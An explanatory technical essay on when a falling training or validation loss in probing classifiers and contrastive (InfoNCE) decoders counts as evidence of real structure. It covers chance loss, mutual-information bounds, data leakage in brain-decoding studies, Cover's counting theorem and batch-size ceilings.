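# Whether falling loss in a trained probe is evidence of real structure in the data

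## What a probe's loss measures and why it can fall

A probe is a model, usually a small one, that researchers train to predict a property from data or from another model's internal activations. If a simple classifier can tell nouns from verbs using only the vectors a language model uses to encode words, researchers usually infer that those vectors carry grammatical information. Belinkov's critical review of the method, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), traces what may be the first uses of probes in language processing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word) to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

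Training a probe means adjusting its parameters to reduce the training loss. The loss nearly always falls, even on pure noise, so treating the fall as evidence of a real relation in the data requires knowing what the loss measures and what else could have lowered it.

### Two examples

The most common probe is a linear classifier. At each layer, a language model encodes each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of numbers called the representation, $h$. The probe computes $Wh + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of constants (*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, 2026). This gives one score per possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the language model. For example, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injected one of nine sentences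 into a language model's activations and trained a linear probe to identify the sentence from the activations at a later layer.

Other probes match items instead of sorting them into classes. *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) used recordings of 169 volunteers listening to speech, made with sensors outside the skull that measured the brain's magnetic fields (MEG) or voltages (EEG). A network turned each three-second stretch of brain signal into an array of numbers, and an existing speech model turned each three-second stretch of sound into an array of the same size. The more closely the two arrays matched, the higher the probability the network gave to that sound. The network was trained to pick the true sound from the candidates in a batch of 128, using a contrastive loss from the InfoNCE family. The pairing of brain signal and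 sound serves as the label, so no one has to label anything by hand. On the best of four datasets, the right sound was among the network's top ten guesses out of 1,594 candidates 72.5% of the time, compared with about 2% for uniform guessing.

### Loss, entropy and mutual information

Both probes minimise the same kind of loss, cross-entropy. For a single example it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits). A probe that gives the correct answer 90% pays 0.105 nats, one that gives it 50% pays 0.693, and one that gives it 1% pays 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The training loss is the average over the $N$ examples in the fit:

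$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q(t_i \mid r_i)$$

where $q(t_i \mid r_i)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the true label $t_i$ given the representation $r_i$.

A loss means little without a point of comparison, and the natural one is the chance loss: what a predictor pays if it ignores the input and states only how frequent each label is. This equals the entropy of the labels,

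$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t)\ln p(t),$$

which measures how uncertain the label is before anyone looks at the input. For two equally common classes it is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats. For $K$ equally common classes it is $\ln K$, so about 2.20 for the nine sentences and 4.85 for a batch of 128 sounds. Unequal classes have a lower chance loss. If 90% of the examples carry one label and 10% the other, it is only 0.325 nats, and a probe that starts at 0.693 can lose more than half its loss just by learning that one label is common. Only a fall below the chance loss is of any interest.

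How far below matters too, and mutual information is the quantity that gives the distance a meaning. It is the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the representation: $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T\mid R)$, where $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that estimating this quantity is what probing amounts to. Their derivation splits the loss that a probe would have, on average, over fresh examples into two parts:

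$$\text{expected loss} = H(T\mid R) + \text{KL}$$

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. With a frozen representation, $H(T\mid R)$ cannot change, so training can lower the expected loss only by shrinking the KL term. Because the KL term is never negative, the chance loss minus the expected loss is a lower bound on the mutual information. If a probe for two balanced classes has an expected loss of 0.45 nats, the representation holds at least 0.243 nats (0.35 bits) about the label, and a better probe might find more.

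The bound does not hold for the training loss. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so the representation carries no information about them and no probe can have an expected loss below their entropy, 0.693 nats. A flexible enough probe can still memorize every label in the training set and drive its training loss to zero. Subtracting that loss from the entropy would give an estimate of 0.693 nats of information when the true amount is zero.

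### Training, validation and test sets

*Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, compares linear regression, a very simple probe, with a constant that ignores the input. Regression with all its weights at zero is that constant, so the fitted regression can never do worse than the constant on the training data. Some other setting of the weights will almost always do slightly better, even when the data are random noise.

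Researchers therefore divide their examples. They fit the probe on the training set. On the validation set, which they keep out of the fitting, they compute the validation loss and use it to choose between versions of the probe or to decide when to stop. Défossez and colleagues, for example, stopped training after ten rounds without improvement on the validation set and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Since the best of many versions is partly the luckiest, a third portion, the test set, stays closed until the choices are over. The Edinburgh notes tell of a competitor in an online prediction contest who kept adjusting his model to the public leaderboard, reached second place, and dropped below one of the organisers' baselines once a second, hidden test set decided the ranking. (Usage is loose: many papers have only two sets and call the held-out one either name.)

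Deciding which examples go in each set is harder than deciding how large to make the sets. In the speech experiment, several volunteers heard the same sounds, so a random division of the recordings would have put one listener's response to a sentence in the training set and another listener's response to the same sentence in the test set. Défossez and colleagues assigned each sound to a single set, regardless of who heard it, and discarded segments that overlapped two sets. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) takes a smaller precaution of the same kind by using only the training examples to compute the mean and spread for rescaling the probe's inputs.

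### Four explanations of a falling training loss

Researchers hope the loss falls because the representation encodes the property of interest and the probe has learned to decode it. In that case the validation loss falls too, because the relation between the representation and the property also holds for new examples.

A shortcut feature has the same effect on both curves. It is a real regularity that predicts the label but is not the property under study. For example, eye activity follows the structure of speech that a person attends to, even when there is nothing to look at, and the heartbeat varies with the intensity of a story. MEG sensors pick up signals from both. A network could in principle use eye signals to help match brain recordings to speech, and this would also work on sentences that were not in its training data. For this reason, Semenkov, Kleeva and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable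 MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech*, removed eye and heart components from their recordings before training.

Leakage also lowers validation loss. It occurs when information about the validation examples reaches the probe through its training data or through how the data was split. EEG recordings are prone to it. *CoupleFlow* (2026) describes how each trial (one continuous stretch of listening) has its own slow features: electrode contact, gradual drifts and the listener's posture. The listener attends to the same side throughout a trial. If someone cuts trials into short windows and assigns these at random to the training and validation sets, a probe can identify which trial a window came from and output the side it learned for that trial.

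*Breaking Shortcut Learning for Cross-Trial EEG-Guided Target Speech Extraction via Two-Stage Training* (2026) tests a model that uses EEG to pick out the voice a listener is attending to. The researchers paired each trial's EEG with audio from a different trial, so that the EEG held no valid information about the speech, and retrained the model. Its scores on held-out windows of the same trials did not drop. Some leaks are smaller. When the *CoupleFlow* team kept whole trials apart but let the same stories recur in training and test, no model gained more than 2.0 percentage points.

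The remaining possibility is that the probe memorises individual examples in a way that doesn't carry over to new ones. This lowers the training loss but not the validation loss, which often rises above chance level because a probe that has memorised its examples tends to answer new ones confidently, and confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. A falling loss on a clean validation set is therefore good evidence against memorisation, but it is weaker evidence when the same items recur in new examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* describes how a part-of-speech probe can memorise a label for each word, because the vector contains information about the word's identity. Most words in the validation sentences also appear in the training data, so this memorisation lowers the validation loss too.

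### How much a curve is worth as evidence

Asking whether a falling loss is "consistent with" real structure gets nowhere, since it nearly always is. A better question is a comparison: how much more probable is this curve if the structure exists than if it does not? Statisticians call the answer a likelihood ratio,

$$\frac{P(\text{curve}\mid\text{structure})}{P(\text{curve}\mid\text{no structure})},$$

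and it works as a multiplier. Someone who gave the structure even odds beforehand multiplies those odds by the ratio.

In one invented case, a large probe reaches zero training loss in 100% of runs on data with a signal and 99% of runs on data without one. The likelihood ratio is 1.00/0.99, or about 1.01, which raises a reader's confidence that there is a signal from 50% to 50.3%. The 99% is plausible because large networks can fit randomly assigned labels. In another invented case, validation loss falls clearly below chance in 80% of runs with a signal and 1% of runs without one. The ratio is 80, which raises 50% confidence to almost 99%. A sceptic who started at 1% would end at about 45%, a large change that still leaves the question open.

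The ratio's weak point is its 1% denominator, which assumes that without structure, only luck could lower the validation loss. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the split leaks, and that a leaking split produces the fall 90% of the time. The probability of the curve without structure is then $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.01$, about 19%, and the ratio drops from 80 to roughly 4. With these numbers, most of the value of a validation curve depends on how sure one is that the split doesn't leak.

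Researchers can sometimes measure the denominator instead of guessing it, by destroying the relation and repeating the whole procedure. The mismatched EEG test did this. The model scored as well without the relation as with it, so the ratio was close to 1, and a high score on windows from the same trials was little or no evidence that the model followed the brain's response to speech. The researchers swapped whole trials, which kept each trial recognisable and so preserved the leak. If they had shuffled the windows one by one, they would have removed the leak along with the relation. The score would presumably have collapsed, and the original result would have looked sound.

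### Three claims that a curve may have to support

The ratio depends on what "structure" means, which has been vague so far. The weakest claim is that the data contain *some* regularity linking input to label. A validation loss well below chance, on a split without leaks, is strong evidence for that.

The next claim is that the data contain the particular regularity the researcher is interested in. In the speech experiments, a network that picks the right sound out of a thousand candidates has found something in the brain signal, but it might be the meaning of the words or only the rhythm of sound and silence. Semenkov and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not show what the network detected. Their decoder ranked the right sound first among 1,005 candidates 39.8% of the time. To find out how, they replaced the stretches of MEG that coincided with a given feature of the speech,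 such as a vowel or a pause, with recordings from moments without that feature. As a control, they used recordings from other moments with the feature. For 15 of 19 features, the replacement without the feature worsened the ranking more than the control did. The largest effects came from silence (about 76 places in the ranking), loudness (61), vowels (39) and abrupt onsets of sound (36). They warn against using these figures to rank the features, since a pause takes up more of a recording than the start of a word does. The results still suggest that much of the decoder's success depends on fairly basic acoustics.

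The strongest claim about a probe on another model's activations is that the model *uses* the property in its own work. Falling probe loss doesn't establish this. The Columbia page compares the probe to a network that learns to label the objects in a camera's photographs. The photographs contain the information, but the network does the classifying, so nobody concludes that the camera has learned to classify images. Belinkov attributes the difficulty to the order of training. Researchers train the original model first, freeze it, and then train the probe on its representations, so the probe's loss never depends on what the original model does with them.

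To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the representation and watch the model's behaviour, and the experiments that Belinkov reviews had mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's activations, and the model did better on tests of subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) erased properties such as part of speech from a model's representations and found that removing a property that a probe could predict accurately did not always harm the model much. The properties and methods differed, so both results may well be right, but researchers could not have predicted from the probes' losses alone which outcome to expect.

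## What training loss and validation loss can prove in theory

A linear probe with enough dimensions can fit any labels, including coin flips. The exact number of dimensions it needs follows from geometry, and explains why a low training loss alone is weak evidence of real structure.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

There are $2^n$ ways to assign one of two labels to each of $n$ representations, where each representation is a vector of $d$ numbers. A linear probe can get all the labels right if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more) separates the two labels. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, counted the labellings that allow this. Cover and Efron credit the much older geometry behind this count to Steiner, who covered two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli, who extended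 it to $d$ dimensions.

The count assumes that the boundary passes through the origin and that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of the vectors are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof. Let $C(n,d)$ be the number of separable labellings of $n$ points, and add one more point. If a boundary that separates the old points can pass through the new one, a tiny tilt puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(n,d-1)$ of the old labellings double, and

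$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1).$$

A single point has two separable labellings. Working upwards from there gives

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

Dividing by $2^n$ gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. If $n$ is at most $d$, there are too few tosses to reach $d$ heads, so every labelling is separable. If $n = 2d$, there are $2d-1$ tosses, and fewer than $d$ heads is as likely as $d$ or more, so half the labellings are separable. For example, 8 of the 16 labellings of four points in a plane are separable.

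With 2,000 training examples and representations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe can separate all $2^{2000}$ labellings, because there are fewer examples than dimensions. The researcher's real labels are just one of those labellings. Even with four times as much data, or 8,000 examples, the probe can still fit about 98% of labellings perfectly. The share drops to half at 8,192 examples and to about 1% at 8,400. (The constant $b$ in the probe acts as one extra dimension, which changes these figures very little.) More flexible probes can fit arbitrary labels on even larger datasets, because Cover's count applies to any boundary that is linear in its adjustable parameters, and a quadratic boundary in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million of them.

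Once a probe classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights can bring the training loss as close to zero as desired. Multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than one leaves the boundary where it is and makes every prediction more confident. If an example's correct label leads by a score of 1, its loss is 0.313 nats. With weights ten times larger, the loss is 0.00005 nats. A separating boundary is also easy to find if one exists. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) recounts an early theorem about the perceptron, Rosenblatt's learning machine of 1957. If a separating boundary exists, the perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes before finding one. Modern probes use gradient descent on the cross-entropy, which has no suboptimal local minima for a linear probe. A penalty on large weights or early stopping will keep the loss above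 zero, but it can still be far below chance.

Real activations can violate the assumption of general position. If the same vector occurs twice with different labels, as happens when a probe reads fixed word vectors, no boundary can classify both correctly. Activations that only lie close to a low-dimensional surface satisfy the assumption, but separating arbitrary labels may then take very large weights and very long training. A probe can still lower its training loss by fitting noise when examples outnumber dimensions. When $n$ is much larger than $d$, a standard approximation puts the average fall in training loss on random labels at $d/2n$ nats, so training on 100,000 coin-flip labels in 4,096 dimensions would still bring the loss about 0.02 nats below chance.

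### What a perfect fit implies for the next example

In an earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), Cover asked how often a perfect fit to the training data determines the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if two boundaries that both fit the training data perfectly put it on opposite sides. With no more examples than dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. His formula gives the probability that a new point is ambiguous as about 98% for 8,192 examples in 4,096 dimensions, and about a third when there are four times as many examples as dimensions.

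These figures assume that all separable labellings are equally likely. Cover explicitly left out the tendency of real categories to cluster and of training to place the boundary midway between them, both of which help in practice. A probe with 2,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions may therefore predict new labels very well. But zero training loss is no reason to expect that it will, because the loss would also be zero if the labels were assigned by coin flip.

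Training examples alone can provide evidence if we measure how few dimensions are enough to separate the labels. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with manifold capacity. The experiments grouped a language model's activations by the true label of an intermediate step in a reasoning problem, then estimated the smallest number of dimensions in which the labels were still separable after a random projection. This method needs no trained probe or data split, which avoids some of the effects that make probes look too good in high dimensions. By Cover's count, 2,000 randomly labelled points need about 1,000 dimensions to be separable, so if the labels on that many points stayed separable in 50, they would be very unlikely to be random. The separability might still come from a shortcut feature. The experiments also trained ordinary linear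 probes on the same activations.

### Why fresh examples give a bound

Validation loss supports a much stronger conclusion, a lower bound on the mutual information. To prove it, let $p(t\mid r)$ be the true probability of label $t$ given representation $r$. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ inside the logarithm of the expected loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(T\mid R)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\ln p(T\mid R)]}_{H(T\mid R)} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(T\mid R)}{q(T\mid R)}\right]}_{\text{KL}}$$

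and since $H(T\mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R)$,

$$\text{expected loss} = H(T) - I(T;R) + \text{KL}.$$

The KL term cannot be negative. To see why, use the fact that $\ln x$ is never larger than $x-1$. For any representation, the average of $\ln(q/p)$ under $p$ is then at most $\sum_t q(t\mid r) - 1$, which is zero because the probe's probabilities add up to one. The KL term is the same average with its sign reversed. Dropping it leaves

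$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - \text{expected loss}.$$

For balanced binary labels and an expected loss of 0.60, the representation holds at least $0.693 - 0.60 = 0.093$ nats of information about the label. A contrastive loss also gives a lower bound on information, but the batch size limits how large that bound can be.

The average loss over a set of examples is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss only if the probe was complete before anyone looked at those examples. On the training set, the average is too low because the probe depends on the same examples it is scored on.

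The same algebra also holds on the training set if $p$ stands for the sample frequencies instead of the true probabilities, but it then bounds how much information the vectors carry about the labels *in that sample*. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the vectors a language model computes for words in context are practically always unique. Each vector therefore occurs once, with one label, so within the sample it identifies that label with certainty. The training-set bound is correct, but the quantity it bounds is at its maximum whatever the labels are, even if they were assigned by coin flips.

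### Sampling error

Validation loss only estimates the expected loss. Suppose the validation loss of 0.60 comes from 200 examples, and the losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.035 nats, so the gap of 0.093 is about 2.6 standard errors. That is good evidence that the information is above zero, but weaker evidence about the amount, because the 95% lower confidence bound is only about 0.035 nats. Ten times as many examples would raise the bound to about 0.075.

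This calculation can easily be too optimistic because it treats the examples as independent, and 200 windows from ten EEG trials may not be. If all the losses within a trial rose and fell together, there would in effect be ten examples and a standard error of 0.16, which is larger than the gap. Rare, confident mistakes are another problem. A probe that gives one true label a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats on that example, which adds 0.069 to the average over 200 examples and removes most of the gap. A validation set without such an example doesn't reveal this risk. Setting a minimum for the probe's probabilities in advance, say 1%, limits how much one mistake can add to the loss.

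Choosing the probe with the lowest validation loss also biases that loss downward. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 models for each estimate, picked the one with the best validation loss, and computed the estimate on a separate test set. Had they reported the winning validation loss instead, it could have been low partly by luck. The lowest of 50 independent estimates is on average about 2.2 standard errors below their mean, or 0.08 nats in the example above. Probes scored on the same examples have correlated losses, so the real bias would be smaller. A permutation test that repeats the whole selection on shuffled labels can measure it.

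Researchers know the chance loss exactly if they balanced the labels themselves. Otherwise they estimate it, often by fitting a second predictor that ignores the input. If this baseline has the label frequencies wrong, a probe can beat it just by getting them right, without using its input. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* that the gain over a baseline cannot exceed the true mutual information if the baseline is at least as close to the true label frequencies as the probe's average prediction is.

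### Informative representation or capable probe?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high accuracy means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has just learned the task. This began a disagreement about how to interpret the decomposition. Pimentel and colleagues called the question a false dichotomy because they consider the two to be the same thing. They argued that researchers should use the best probe they can get, however complex, because a smaller KL term makes the bound tighter.

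In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) used the same equation to defend the dichotomy. They argued that, since $H(T)$ is fixed, a low loss can come from high mutual information, which means the representation is informative, or from a low KL term, which means the probe has learned the task.

Even a capable probe cannot achieve a below-chance expected validation loss from an uninformative representation. If $I(T;R)$ is zero, the expected loss is $H(T) + \text{KL}$, which is never below chance. The probe can at best match the label frequencies, which brings the KL term to zero and the loss to chance. An expected loss of 0.60 therefore shows that the representation holds some information about the labels, but not how much. It could reflect 0.093 nats of information and a perfect probe, or 0.40 nats and a probe that fails to use 0.307 of them.

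Their alternative can occur on the training set, because the last term can be negative when measured on the training examples. For a probe that has memorised coin flips, it is $-0.693$.

Their reading also helps when comparing two representations, because a lower loss may only mean that one of them is easier to learn from. Pimentel and colleagues, for example, probed for parts of speech in eleven languages, using the contextual vectors of the language model BERT and, as a baseline, fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word. BERT's vectors identify the word, so in principle they contain all the information in the fastText vectors. Yet BERT had the higher test loss in six of the eleven languages. In Turkish, its loss was 0.36 bits against 0.23 for fastText, out of a label entropy of 3.03. Both losses are valid evidence of information, giving lower bounds of 2.67 and 2.80 bits. But subtracting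 one from the other would suggest that BERT's vectors contain less information than the baseline, which is impossible, so the difference must come from the KL terms.

Part of Hewitt and Liang's worry remains, but it concerns whether the original model or the probe learned the task, not whether the information is there. Pimentel and colleagues prove that, if BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, its vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences themselves. In that case, a lower bound on the information in the vectors is also a lower bound on the information in the raw text, so it isn't evidence that the language model worked anything out. Zhu and Rudzicz are right that the original model learning a task differs from the probe learning it, but mutual information is the wrong measure of that difference.

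Their practical advice was to subtract the probe's loss on the real task from its loss on a control task with the same inputs but random labels. If the probe fits both tasks equally well, the two KL terms cancel, but nobody can compute either term, so nobody can check that they cancel. The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang gave each word a fixed random label, so any vector that identifies the word determines the label. Zhu and Rudzicz compared this approach with a control that randomises the representation instead, across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, and reported that the two criteria agree closely. The rank correlations were between 0.09 and 0.16, which is weak by ordinary standards, though about as high as those they found between accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion.

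### Why a flat loss is weak evidence of absence

If the validation loss never drops below chance, the representation may hold no information about the label, or the probe may be unable to use the information it holds. Suppose the representation consists of two coin flips, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and the label is whether they match. The representation determines the label completely, so the mutual information is the full 0.693 nats, yet no linear probe can beat chance. With the product of the two numbers as a third coordinate, a linear probe can drive its loss to zero, although the product adds no information in Shannon's sense.

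Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced a measure that captures the difference. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of predictors an observer may use, such as all linear probes. The family has to include the option of ignoring the input. The uncertainty that remains is the loss of the best predictor in the family, and predictive V-information is the reduction from knowing the representation:

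$$H_\mathcal{V}(T\mid R) = \inf_{q\in\mathcal{V}}\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(T\mid R)], \qquad I_\mathcal{V}(R\to T) = H_\mathcal{V}(T) - H_\mathcal{V}(T\mid R).$$

If the family contains every possible predictor, V-information is ordinary mutual information. It is zero for every family when the representation and the label are independent, but it can also be zero for a particular family when they are dependent, as it is for linear probes and the two coin flips. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so they have the same mutual information with any label as the original text, but the usable information for a realistic reader is close to zero. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea to learned representations, where a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total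 information but little usable information.

For a family that can state the true label frequencies, V-information splits the probe's KL term in two:

$$\text{KL} = \big[I(T;R) - I_\mathcal{V}(R\to T)\big] + \big[\text{expected loss} - H_\mathcal{V}(T\mid R)\big].$$

The first bracket is information that no probe in the family can use. The second is how far this probe falls short of the best one in its family, usually because it had too little data or was poorly trained. A flat loss means only that the two together cancel out whatever information there is.

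The second bracket can be large enough to push the loss above chance. Pimentel and Cotterell illustrate this with two independent variables and a predictor initially biased towards expecting them to match. With two classes, it gives the matching class a probability of 2/3 and is right half the time, so its average loss is 0.752 nats, compared with 0.693 for ignoring the input. They found the same effect in real data when they trained probes to label grammatical relations between words, on samples ranging from a single example to a whole annotated corpus. With little English data, probes on BERT-type vectors did worse than a predictor that used only label frequencies, while probes on the simpler fastText vectors did better than that predictor. BERT's vectors still held useful information, which a test using only small samples would have missed. In earlier experiments by Pimentel and colleagues,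 with 192,042 English training tokens, BERT's test loss on this task was 0.45 bits, compared with 1.00 for fastText and a label entropy of 4.48.

A small validation set can also make a real effect hard to detect. With 200 examples and a standard error of 0.035 nats, a probe whose true expected loss is 0.03 nats below chance would fail to reach significance on a one-sided 5% test about four times in five.

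For a linear probe trained to its minimum, the chance loss minus the training loss is on average an *upper* bound on the linearly usable information, and the chance loss minus the validation loss gives a lower bound. The upper bound holds because the trained probe fits the training examples at least as well as the best linear probe for the whole population does, so its training loss is on average no higher than $H_\mathcal{V}(T\mid R)$. If the chance loss is 0.693 nats, the training loss 0.45 and the validation loss 0.60, the usable information lies between 0.093 and 0.243 nats, up to sampling error. If both losses stay at chance with 20,000 examples in ten dimensions, there is very little linearly usable information. With 2,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the training loss goes to zero, so the upper bound is the entire entropy of the labels, which would be an upper bound for any representation.

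Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee that uses training data alone. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the V-information measured on the $n$ training examples differs from the true value by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_n + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the log-probabilities and $\mathfrak{R}_n$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit random signs. For a family that can fit any labelling, the first term makes the guarantee empty. Even the second is demanding. For a probe that never states a probability below 1%, 2,000 examples and 95% confidence, it comes to 0.56 nats, when balanced binary labels have only 0.693 to give. Getting it down to 0.05 would take about 250,000 examples. A validation set of 2,000, with the standard deviation assumed earlier, has a standard error of 0.011.

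## How batch size sets the range of a contrastive loss

Label frequencies determine the chance loss of a probe that sorts inputs into classes. For a probe that matches items, as in the speech experiment, the researcher sets the chance loss by choosing how many candidates to put in a batch. A network that scores all candidates alike has a loss of 4.16 nats in batches of 64 and 8.32 in batches of 4,096. The batch size also caps how much information the loss can reveal.

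### Picking one partner out of N

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced the contrastive loss InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). They wanted networks to learn from unlabelled speech, images and text by predicting a later part of a signal from an earlier part. Predicting every detail would use much of a network's capacity, so they required the network only to recognise the true continuation among other candidates.

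For each training step, researchers draw $N$ pairs, $(x_1,y_1)$ to $(x_N,y_N)$, such as brain recordings and sounds. The network turns each item into a vector and computes a score $f(x_i,y_j)$ for every combination. For each $x_i$, the loss is the cross-entropy of a softmax over its $N$ scores:

$$\ell_i = -\ln\frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}$$

Researchers call the $N-1$ wrong candidates negatives.

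The classes are the $N$ possible positions of the true partner in the batch, all equally likely, so the chance loss is $\ln N$. If the true partner always scores 2 points higher than every other candidate, the loss is 0.34 in a batch of 4 and 3.57 in a batch of 256. The network is equally good in both cases, but the higher loss is further below chance (1.98 nats, compared with 1.05).

$N$ has to include every candidate in the softmax, but the way candidates are counted differs between papers. *Rethinking InfoNCE* (Wu, Wu and Huang, 2021) uses $K$ for the number of negatives alone, so the chance loss there is $\ln(K+1)$. SimCLR, a popular method for images, makes two altered copies of each picture. It compares each copy with all the other copies in the batch (Rabin, Davis and colleagues, 2024, *Overfitting In Contrastive Learning?*). With a batch of 256 pictures, each copy therefore has 511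 candidates, and the chance loss is $\ln 511 \approx 6.24$, not $\ln 256 \approx 5.55$.

### From the loss to a bound on information

Van den Oord and colleagues gave the inequality

$$I(X;Y) \ge \ln N - \text{expected loss},$$

but their derivation used an approximation. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, gave the first full proof and showed that the approximation was unnecessary.

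A short proof follows from the general validation-loss bound in the previous section. Let $T$ be the position of $x$'s true partner among the candidates $y_1,\dots,y_N$, with every position equally likely, so that $H(T)=\ln N$. The general bound then gives

$$\text{expected loss} \ge \ln N - I(T;\,x,y_1,\dots,y_N).$$

It remains to show that the information about the position is at most $I(X;Y)$. The candidates alone reveal nothing about the position, because they all come independently from the same distribution. Whatever the network can learn about $T$ therefore comes from adding $x$:

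$$I(T;\,x,y_1,\dots,y_N) = H(x\mid y_1,\dots,y_N) - H(x\mid y_1,\dots,y_N,T).$$

Once the position is known, only the true partner is informative about $x$, so the last term is $H(X\mid Y)$. The term before it is at most $H(X)$, so the difference is at most $H(X)-H(X\mid Y)=I(X;Y)$.

In practice the true partner of $x_i$ is always candidate $i$. This is harmless as long as the network's score for each pair does not depend on the pair's position or on the rest of the batch. Batch normalisation can break this condition.

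Since a cross-entropy is never negative, the estimate $\ln N - \text{loss}$ can never exceed $\ln N$, however much information the pairs share. Rearranging the inequality also gives a floor: on fresh data, the expected loss cannot be lower than $\ln N - I(X;Y)$. If the pairs share 1 nat, the values are:

| Candidates | Chance loss | Lowest possible expected loss | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
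| 64 | 4.16 | 3.16 | 24% |
| 256 | 5.55 | 4.55 | 18% |
| 4,096 | 8.32 | 7.32 | 12% |

If the pairs share 1 nat of information, a network whose validation loss falls from 8.32 to 7.4 and stops has captured nearly all of it, even though the drop may look small. If they share only 0.1 nats, even a perfect network with 256 candidates lowers the loss by less than 2%.

Using smaller batches for validation than for training can also make a network appear to have learned something. A network that has learned nothing has a loss of 5.55 in training batches of 256 and 4.16 in validation batches of 64. A smaller final batch has a similar but weaker effect. Splitting 300 validation pairs into batches of 256 leaves 44 pairs in the second batch, where the chance loss is 3.78. Averaging the two batch losses gives 4.66, which looks like 0.88 nats of learning.

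### How loose the bound is

*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proves that InfoNCE stays below the true information for any finite batch. The shortfall comes from replacing $H(x\mid y_1,\dots,y_N)$ with $H(X)$ in the proof above. The two differ because the candidates include $x$'s partner, so they reveal something about $x$ even to someone who doesn't know which candidate is the partner.

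For example, let $x$ be a fair coin flip and $y$ an exact copy, so that they share 0.693 nats. In a batch of two, the wrong candidate matches $x$ half the time, and then the network can only guess. Its best expected loss is 0.347 nats, so the bound certifies 0.347 nats of information, half the true amount. In a batch of 256 it certifies 0.691. (Ryu and colleagues also give a formula for the highest value InfoNCE can reach, which appears to be slightly too strict. For the coin and a batch of two it allows 0.415 bits, but a perfect network achieves 0.5.)

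The shortfall is therefore tiny when the batch is large relative to the information. In *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation*, Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021) used InfoNCE to find compact descriptions of physical systems. They compressed a block of the system into a few discrete variables and estimated how much information those variables share with distant parts. A variable with two values can share at most 0.69 nats, so the $\ln N$ ceiling is easy to avoid. The ceiling is an obstacle for natural images, because two views of an image probably share more than $\ln N$ nats, according to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021).

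Using a larger batch at evaluation raises the ceiling without retraining. Poole and colleagues point out that the best possible scoring function does not depend on the batch size, so researchers can train with small batches and use a large one only for the estimate. They also propose a family of bounds with a ceiling of $\ln(N/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With 256 candidates, setting $\alpha = 0.1$ raises the ceiling from 5.55 to 7.85 nats but makes the estimates noisier.

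No method can raise the ceiling indefinitely. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any procedure that computes a lower bound from $n$ examples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that for $n \ge 50$ the number it returns is, with probability at least 96%, no larger than

$$2\ln n + 5.$$

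Here $n$ is the total number of examples, not the batch size. With a million pairs the limit is 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion pairs.

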